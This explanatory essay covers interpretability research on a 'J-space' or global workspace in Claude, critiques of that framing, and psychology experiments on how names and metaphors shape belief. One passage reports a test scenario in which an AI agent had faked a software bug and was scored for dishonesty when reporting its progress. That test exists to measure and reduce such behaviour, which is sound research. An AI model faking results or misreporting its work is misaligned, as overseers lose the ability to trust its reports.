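Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988. It treats the brain as a collection of specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. You can then describe it, reason about it or act on it. The workspace holds very little at once, so information has to compete for entry. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting. Their version also predicts "ignition", in which brain activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself when you become aware of a stimulus. Otherwise, the activity quickly dies away.

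The theory is about what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, action and report. Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience feels like. Some researchers think the two are the same, while others think a system could have one without the other. Gurnee and colleagues compare Claude's processing with access consciousness but take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

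### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find activations that make a model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later. Slightly changing the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final layer's activations at that position and every later position $t'$. A matrix called the Jacobian describes these effects.

On a single prompt, the effects depend partly on what the prompt asks for. Suppose it tells the model to answer "yes" if an animal is a mammal. Pushing the activations towards "whale" would then make "yes" more likely, but this wouldn't happen in most other texts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

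$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{t' \ge t},$$

where $L$ is the final layer and the angle brackets stand for the average.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this average to turn activations into a ranked list of tokens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. When Claude processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$. It finds much the same words in later layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

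Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these vectors can usually produce any activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. The J-space part of the model's activations accounts for at most about 10% of their variance. The same neurons also carry everything outside the J-space, so it isn't a separate region of the network. It also isn't a mathematical subspace.

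### Five properties

The method guarantees some connection between the J-space and what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues tested this connection and four other properties that people associate with conscious access. In most of the experiments, they swapped the J-lens vector for one word with the vector for another and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

| Property | Example | Result in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
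|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | The model chooses a sport, and the researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | The new item was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Directed modulation | The model concentrates on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | Concepts often appeared when the model had to think about them, and almost never without any mention of them |
| Internal reasoning | Swap "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
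| Flexible generalisation | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" when the model has a Spanish passage | Reports and inferences changed, but the model continued the passage in Spanish |

The France example was a favourable one, since swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials about countries but in none of the 48 about numbers. The evidence for modulation is also weaker than it looks, because mentioning a concept often put it in the J-space nearly as reliably as telling the model to concentrate on it. But telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence, so the model has some control.

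The selectivity experiment is more impressive. Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the researchers inserted a French sentence.

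The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in tasks the swap didn't affect as in tasks it did. A word's presence in the J-space therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it for the current task, which matters for anyone who treats the J-lens as a way to read Claude's thoughts.

The best evidence about reasoning comes from directions that the researchers found without the lens. For 90 two-step questions, they averaged activations to find a direction for the unspoken middle step, such as "China". They then split each direction into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer to match the new middle step in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer this way in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the J-space.

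Finally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

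They describe the tasks the model can still do without the J-space as "automatic" and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The Spanish experiment partly avoids this problem, because continuing a text and naming its language differ in how automatic they are in any ordinary sense of the word. Noticing the inserted French sentence is a less convincing example of an automatic task, since the model had to answer a question about the passage's language.

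### What the names imply

Global workspace theory involves more than these five properties. Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence of separate modules with specific functions outside the J-space. Claude lacks the recurrent loops that broadcast information in the brain, because information only moves forwards through the layers as the model computes each token. The researchers saw some competition for the J-space but were unsure whether it resembled ignition, and they don't know what puts a representation there. They conclude that the J-space has many of the workspace's functional properties but only some of its architectural ones. Their title leaves out this qualification and says that these representations "form a global workspace".

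"J-space" refers only to a method, so it leaves these questions open. A third name, "cognitive space", comes from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda wrote one of three responses that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

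| Name | What it implies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | Anyone who applies the same formula to the same model will find these directions, and they tend to affect later words | Mostly follows from the definition |
| Cognitive space | The model stores intermediate results there and uses them in later steps | Good for Claude, mixed for another model |
| Global workspace | Specialised modules compete to put information in a small shared space, which broadcasts it to all of them | Limited capacity and wide influence, but no modules |

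"Global workspace" can also suggest that Claude is conscious, which none of the experiments tested. Nanda also calls the cognitive space a "working memory", and the essay *Working Memory or Global Workspace* (izaktait) contrasts that name with Anthropic's. "Working memory" comes from psychology too but has a weaker association with consciousness.

Nanda separates four claims in the paper. He is convinced that a cognitive space exists and that the J-lens finds it better than the logit lens does. He is somewhat convinced that the J-lens is useful for investigating why a model misbehaved. He takes no strong view on the analogy with a global workspace, which he calls "the least interesting claim".

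Nanda also explains, without referring to the brain, why a model might have a cognitive space. The text after the name "Michael Jordan" might mention basketball, Chicago or neither. It helps if the model looks up these facts as soon as it processes the name and stores each in a standard form that many later computations can use. Programmers write reusable code for the same reason. This explanation predicts most of the five properties, but it doesn't require modules that compete for entry.

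### What Nanda replicated

With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda applied the method to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They say that they replicated the core claims, but the results were mixed:

- Swaps had a weak effect in the expected direction on what the model reported.
- Instructions to think about something had moderate success.
- The lens worked well on multilingual questions and on text with typing errors.
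- The experiments on arithmetic and on planning a rhyme failed, perhaps because of mistakes by the researchers or because Qwen is less capable.

The result for two-step questions matters most to the idea of a cognitive space. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the direction for "France" may work only because it contains some of the direction for "Paris". In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy for Qwen to need a separate middle step.

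The team also found an effect in Qwen that workspace theory had not suggested. Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, for example at a line break showing that apparent prose was a poem. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes. The team calls these results preliminary.

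### Tests that the theory suggested

The borrowed name also attracted Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory and call the result "a landmark in consciousness research". They are most impressed that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. In their theory, becoming conscious of something is just information entering the workspace, so they think a machine could be conscious in the same sense.

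They also list many differences. The brain's workspace should have specialised neurons, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Claude has no activity of its own between prompts, no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. It probably has no sense of being the same self over time. Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the comparison, since it extends their theory to a new kind of system. But they also proposed experiments that could have counted against the comparison, and Gurnee and colleagues ran versions of several of them.

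**Ignition.** In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that nobody had shown all-or-nothing entry into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues later reported an experiment in which they blended the input vectors for two countries, $e_A$ and $e_B$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and gradually raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activations moved smoothly from one country towards the other. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. With the most ambiguous blends, the activations were close to one country in some sentences and the other country in others, with few in between.

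This resembles ignition, but it is weak evidence for a workspace in particular, because activations outside the J-space also switched abruptly, only slightly later and less sharply. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers.

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, which seems like a lot compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. But several vectors can belong to one idea. When Claude processed a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few, including animals Claude had not reached yet.

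Two tasks also interfered with each other. When Claude had to concentrate on a concept and work out a sum while copying a sentence, the answer to the sum appeared in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it had only the sum to work out. The concept and the answer rarely appeared at the same token. Two simple concepts didn't exclude each other in this way.

Psychologists sometimes ask people *not* to give the answer that comes to mind, because withholding an answer seems to require awareness in a way that giving it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude was then asked either to name the country described or to name a different one. Ablating the J-lens vector for "France" in the early part of the workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name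 France, but increased its mistakes about fivefold when it had to avoid France. Ablating another country's vector had a much smaller effect.

The vector for "France" is defined by its tendency to make the model say "France", but in the most informative of the new tests, removing it from earlier layers made the model say "France" more often. Removing it from the later workspace layers made the model say the word less often. The early vector therefore seems to help the model recognise what it has to avoid.

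People can learn to link two overlapping stimuli without being aware of the connection, but they seem to need awareness if there is a gap of a second or two. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version of this delayed-association test for Claude. In some sequences, the first word determines the last, so "violin" always leads to "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word after a longer gap, but not when the two words were next to each other. The commentary gives no figures for this experiment. Predicting the word after a longer gap may also just be harder, so a comparison with equally strong random ablations would be useful.

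The workspace idea also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task. In a test where an AI agent had already faked a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score when reporting on its progress fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Removing 176 J-lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nanda liked this experiment but thought other theories of how language models work could have suggested it equally well.

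### Are there modules and broadcast?

The third invited response is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the name "global workspace", but they distinguish three claims it could express:

1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
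3. The stream is a workspace in the theory's sense, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

They think the paper strongly supports the first claim and gives some evidence for the second. A set of representations could be useful for reasoning without forming a stream. For example, some might help with arithmetic and others with creative writing, through separate mechanisms that hardly affect each other.

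Most of the evidence for broadcast concerns how strongly the network responds to J-lens vectors. In the workspace layers, the next layer of neurons amplifies these vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best relay J-space content from one position to another. To test these heads, they added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" while Claude processed a question, then asked Claude what thought it had detected. Ablating the heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads didn't reduce them.

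Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive. The results are averages, so each head might relay only some of the J-space. The J-lens also selects directions that have large effects on later processing, so their influence on much of the network isn't surprising. Above all, broadcast in the original theory means sending information to every module, and it is unclear what that would mean in a network without modules.

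Butlin and colleagues also warn against inferring consciousness too quickly from a workspace. Researchers developed global workspace theory to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so it could leave out conditions that every living person meets but Claude doesn't, such as having a body. They think the results should modestly raise estimates of the probability that language models are phenomenally conscious, but they remain "highly uncertain".

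### Hoel's critique

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel was much more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that Anthropic dropped the parts of the theory that language models don't satisfy, such as modules and recurrent loops, and kept those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. The J-lens measures how activations affect later output, so in his view it mainly measures reportability. He asks, "how could reportability not involve internal reasoning, or generalization?"

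The objection is partly about whether a theory of consciousness can be tested. Researchers usually judge whether someone is conscious of something by what they report. If a theory defines consciousness as the availability of information for report, its predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source, so they can never conflict. Hoel calls this "strict dependency" and thinks it makes such a theory trivial. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the J-space to argue that Claude is conscious, but Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude is conscious.

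The argument is less successful as a criticism of the experiments. They could have found that reasoning didn't depend on the J-space, because the directions for intermediate steps had most of their variance outside it. Reportability also doesn't explain why swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed "Hola" to "Bonjour" but didn't make Claude continue in French. Hoel could reply that the J-space is still only an "inner monologue", another name he suggests. That name fits many of the results, but it also has plenty of surplus meaning.

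Hoel's stronger point is about the layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of J-lens vectors at different layers and found three blocks in Sonnet 4.5, which they called "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". They admit that their judgement of where the workspace ends was "somewhat post-hoc", and that the transitions are more gradual in some models. Hoel cites an analysis by someone at the company Prime Intellect, who ran Anthropic's code on several open models and found no sharp division into three. That analysis wasn't an exact replication, but Nanda's results for Qwen were also less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. The three blocks may therefore be peculiar to Sonnet 4.5, even though the paper's title refers to "language models" in general. The functional results hold up better across models, since swapping the middle step of a question also worked in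 70% of trials on Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

An AI researcher who commented on Hoel's essay goes further, saying the workspace framing "adds no predictive content" because any efficient network would store and reuse intermediate results. This account is close to Nanda's and explains the spider and France experiments well, but it doesn't obviously predict that removing "France" would make Claude worse at avoiding France. Researchers took that test from the study of consciousness, so the framing added something, even if a better explanation of the result turns up later.

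Others have mostly tried the method on a small scale. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a short example on an open model. In a LessWrong discussion of *A global workspace in language models*, readers who tried the lens found strange words unrelated to the text, mainly in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues had warned that the lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of the network.

### From the paper to the headlines

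Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses more psychological language than the paper. It says a word in Claude's J-space is "on its mind" and has a section called "Claude thinks in its J-space". It also says the researchers tried "deleting the J-space entirely", but they removed only ten vectors at each position, and only in some layers. It describes the successful swap from France to China without mentioning that most swaps of that kind failed at normal strength. But it says near the beginning that none of this shows whether Claude is conscious as people are, or "feels anything at all".

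Claude's descriptions of its own experience are especially easy to misread. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated part of the J-space, these descriptions became flat and mechanical. Claude's descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way, which suggests that the J-space supports this kind of language in general. Someone who knew only the name "global workspace" might instead think the ablation had removed an experience. Anthropic's summary reports both changes.

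Slashdot's coverage lost some of the paper's qualifications. Its headline, *A Silent Workspace In Claude Mirrors Key Features of Human Consciousness*, which links to a VentureBeat story, leaves out the word "access". The summary below restores the word but calls the J-space a "functional digital equivalent" of the brain's workspace, although the paper lists several important differences. It also calls the J-space a "subspace", apparently a misunderstanding caused by the word "space" in the technical name.

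Some commentators were more careful. In *No Space Like J-Space*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts "conscious access" in quotation marks. Hugging Face says the paper does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The law firm Paul, Weiss discussed the paper in a podcast episode titled *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* (Forrest and Caravello). A precondition is something that consciousness can't exist without, and the experiments didn't test whether a global workspace is one. If it is, finding one in Claude would remove one reason to think that Claude isn't conscious, but Claude might still lack other preconditions. Dehaene and Naccache make the stronger claim that information entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of it. People who think consciousness requires living cells would say that a workspace in a computer isn't enough.

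## Experiments on whether names change what readers believe

The headline "Cells That Read Minds" and some of the coverage of Claude's workspace suggest that evocative names change what people believe. Case histories can't establish this, because people who encountered the name usually encountered the researchers' larger claims at the same time, and there is no comparison group that learned about mirror neurons under a plainer name. Psychologists can isolate the effect of a name by giving two groups the same text with one word changed and comparing what they conclude.

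### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. The researchers asked what Addison should do and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and social reform, such as better schools. Four more experiments changed where the metaphor appeared or what people had to do.

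| Where people met "beast" or "virus" | Task | Participants | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In several phrases of the report | Suggest a solution | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| In one word of the first sentence | Suggest a solution | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| In a synonym task before a report with no beast or virus | Suggest a solution | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| In one word of the first sentence | Choose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
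| In one word of the last sentence | Choose what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

Few people thought the metaphor had influenced them. When the researchers asked which part of the report had mattered most, the great majority named something else, usually the statistics.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to research, because participants choosing what to investigate resembles researchers choosing which experiment to run next. Someone who has read the label "deception feature" may look for lies first and only later check whether the feature is active on spy novels. The metaphor had no effect when it came last, which suggests that people use it to interpret what they read afterwards. Names of neural mechanisms often appear in a paper's title, before any of the data.

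In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tried to reproduce the effect in four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and had people rank five policies instead of suggesting their own. The metaphor made no significant difference in any experiment. In the largest, which was big enough to detect a small effect, each person scored from 0 (both top choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement). The averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime made them favour enforcement more, whatever the wording.

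In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated these programmes at 59 in 2011, but a new sample rated them at 37 in 2014. They combined part of Steen's largest experiment with new data of their own, for a total of 876 people. When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, the virus metaphor seemed to make people more inclined to choose enforcement than the beast metaphor did, the opposite of the original finding. When they counted it as reform, 34.0% of people chose enforcement after reading about a beast and 29.6% after reading about a virus.

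The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify the policy, but an effect that reverses when one answer is reclassified is not strong evidence. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with only two options, more street patrols or better education. Of 521 people, 61.0% chose patrols after the beast metaphor and 53.4% after the virus metaphor. The researchers tested whether more than half of the choices matched the metaphor and reported a significant result (p = 0.039). Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the evidence is weaker than that test suggests.

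In the two-option experiment, the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, while Democrats and Republicans differed by 22. That also makes the metaphor look less important than it did in 2011, when Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that its effect was larger than the difference between the parties.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, report a successful replication with 115 people. Their result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and only after they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. In a review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), including Thibodeau, call framing "powerful" but add that its effects are "not inevitable".

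A single word can probably shift some people's preferences slightly. The participants in these experiments were lay readers who saw a metaphor once and had no information about which policy would work. An interpretability researcher may have ablation results that contradict the name, but may also use the name every day for years, and none of these experiments measured the effect of repetition.

### Adding irrelevant neuroscience

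Names such as "global workspace" also borrow from neuroscience, which may make an explanation sound better than it is. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008 with descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the finding. Some versions added neuroscience that explained nothing. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and the added neuroscience attributed this to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

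*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment in which adding neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts. Adding neuroscience to good explanations made them less satisfying to the experts.

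Adding neuroscience also makes a text longer and more technical. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a later paper by Weisberg's group, found that people prefer longer explanations, but Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length didn't explain the whole effect of adding neuroscience. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found that this effect was mild but reliable in lay readers.

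Pictures of brains seem to affect readers' judgments much less than words do. Michael et al. (2013) combined an earlier experiment with ten of their own and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. The difference may partly come from the question readers were asked, since a reader can find an explanation satisfying, such as one that says Claude has a global workspace, without agreeing with it.

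Väth and colleagues then ran their own preregistered online experiment, in which 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, rated explanations from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings, but the effect shrank as expertise increased. The experts rated circular explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

The researchers also had results from a lecture course in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the explanation about knowing facts, this time from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the circular one. This seems to contradict the original experiment, but the course used only one of the 18 findings, and in the online experiment ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and circular explanations.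 An experiment that tests a single name could be misleading for the same reason.

Expertise may protect interpretability researchers less than these results suggest. Someone who knows transformers very well may know no more than a novice about theories of consciousness, and so may struggle to judge whether "global workspace" adds anything. The same person may be much harder to mislead with "circuit" or "attention head". The online experiment is another reason not to rely too much on experts, since some people with years in academic neuroscience rated circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

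### Jargon and empty labels

Even a name that has nothing to do with the brain can make an explanation more satisfying. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people in all. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but could make them more satisfying, because people assumed it filled a gap in them. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites work by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that included an empty label for the phenomenon.

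Of these findings, the one about empty labels is most relevant to the worry that readers would mistake calling the invented neuron U17 an "affection neuron" for an explanation. The effect could be weaker among researchers, who can ask for the ablation results, than among lay readers, most of whom have to assume that somebody else has checked.

*Biology, society, or choice* reports that a biological explanation of behaviour made people more convinced that treatments such as drugs would be effective, and less convinced that psychological or political measures would be. A reader who learns that a model has a "deception feature" might similarly expect that switching the feature off will make the model honest. But the experiment compared explanations that made different claims, so it didn't isolate the effect of a name.

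### Human-like descriptions of AI products

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Nanna Inie and colleagues, tested whether human-like descriptions of AI affect trust. The researchers described fictitious AI systems with and without human-like language. They randomly assigned each of 954 people to one kind of description and asked which of two systems they would be likely to trust. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems with human-like descriptions. The combination of the kind of product and the kind of human-like language seemed to matter more than whether the language was human-like.

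This is evidence against the idea that human-like words make everyone trust AI more, but trust is a poor measure of whether people believe what a name implies. Suppose a description leads some readers to think a system cares about them and others to think it could deceive them. Both groups now believe it has something like a mind, but the first may trust it more and the second less, so average trust might not change. To detect the change in belief, researchers would have to ask what people think the system can do, want or feel.

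The texts were also product descriptions, whose wording customers may discount as advertising. A customer deciding whether to use a product has different concerns from someone reading that researchers found a "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o.

### Measuring human-like language

Another approach is to count how often papers and news reports describe machines as if they were people. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, do this without a list of suspicious words. They replace the name of a thing $x$ in a sentence with a blank and use a language model to estimate what would fit there. The score is

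$$A(s_x) = \log \frac{P_{\text{human}}(s_x)}{P_{\text{non-human}}(s_x)},$$

where the top is the probability of a human pronoun such as "she" and the bottom is the probability of "it" or "its". A score above zero means that the rest of the sentence suggests a person. "The model believes that the user is upset" should therefore score higher than "The model has 12 layers". The scores agree with people's own judgements of how human-like the descriptions are.

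Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to 15 years of research papers. Human-like language increased over the period, and papers related to language models had the most. News headlines scored higher than the papers they cited, which fits what happened when "deception" features in Llama became an AI's "ability to lie". Headlines are also much shorter than papers and have a different audience, so some of the gap may not reflect how journalists understand the research.

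*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extended the work to newer papers with a simpler measure, which counts an abstract $S$ if at least one of its sentences scores above zero:

$$A^{\text{bin}}(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(s_x) > 0 \text{ for some sentence } s_x \text{ in } S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Among abstracts that mention large language models, the share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. However, one sentence is enough for an abstract to count, and some verbs in the high-scoring sentences are routine in papers on language models. Researchers in the field may read these verbs as technical terms, just as programmers who say that a program "waits" for input don't think it feels anything.

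AnthroScore would also miss many evocative names, because it blanks out the name of the thing it scores. "The deception feature is active at layer 20" would be reduced to "is active at layer 20", which doesn't suggest a person. Counting these names would require a different measure, perhaps one based on how far each name goes beyond the evidence in the paper. Even an accurate count would show only what people wrote, not whether anyone came to believe it.

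### A test with one neuron and three names

None of these experiments changed the name of a neuron, feature or attention head and then measured what interpretability researchers concluded. A study that did could give every participant the same evidence about neuron U17, including the passages that activate it and the results of a few ablations. Each participant would be randomly assigned a file that called the neuron "U17", the "family-word neuron" or the "affection neuron".

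The researchers would then need to measure more than whether participants like the name. They could ask each participant to:

- choose three further experiments from a list of ten
- predict whether the neuron will be active on a probate record that mentions two brothers, and on "I love you more than I can say"
- write one sentence about the neuron for a newspaper, which other people would rate without knowing which name the participant saw

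If the name matters, people who saw "affection neuron" should choose more experiments about tone, expect the love letter to activate the neuron and write more about feelings. Half the participants could see the name before the evidence and half after, to test whether the order matters, as it seemed to in the crime experiments.

Recruiting enough people would be difficult. For a comparison of two equal groups on a yes-or-no answer, the total needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is roughly

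$$N = \frac{7.85}{w^2}, \qquad w = \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{2\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that answer yes in each group and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The 18-point difference in the first crime experiment would require about 220 people. An 8-point difference, like the one in 2015, would require about 1,200, which is a lot of interpretability researchers. One solution is to have each participant judge a dozen different units, with the type of name varying from one unit to the next. Using many units would also make the result depend less on the peculiarities of one neuron. The analysis would have to allow for the fact that one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so a dozen judgements from one researcher would be worth less than one each from a dozen researchers.

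Some of the units should come from small networks that programmers built by hand, so that the experimenters know the right answers. Otherwise, the study could show that a name changed people's predictions but not whether the predictions became more or less accurate. An accurate evocative name might help researchers choose a useful experiment sooner than "U17" would. The study should therefore include both accurate and misleading names, and measure how quickly people abandon a misleading one when a new result contradicts it.

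A single-session experiment couldn't reproduce what happens when a field uses a name for ten years. In a longer experiment, researchers could give several teams the same unfamiliar network for a month, name its parts differently for different teams, and compare the teams' experiments and reports. With only a few teams, differences in skill could easily hide the effect of the names, so each team would need to work on several networks, some with evocative names and some with numbers.
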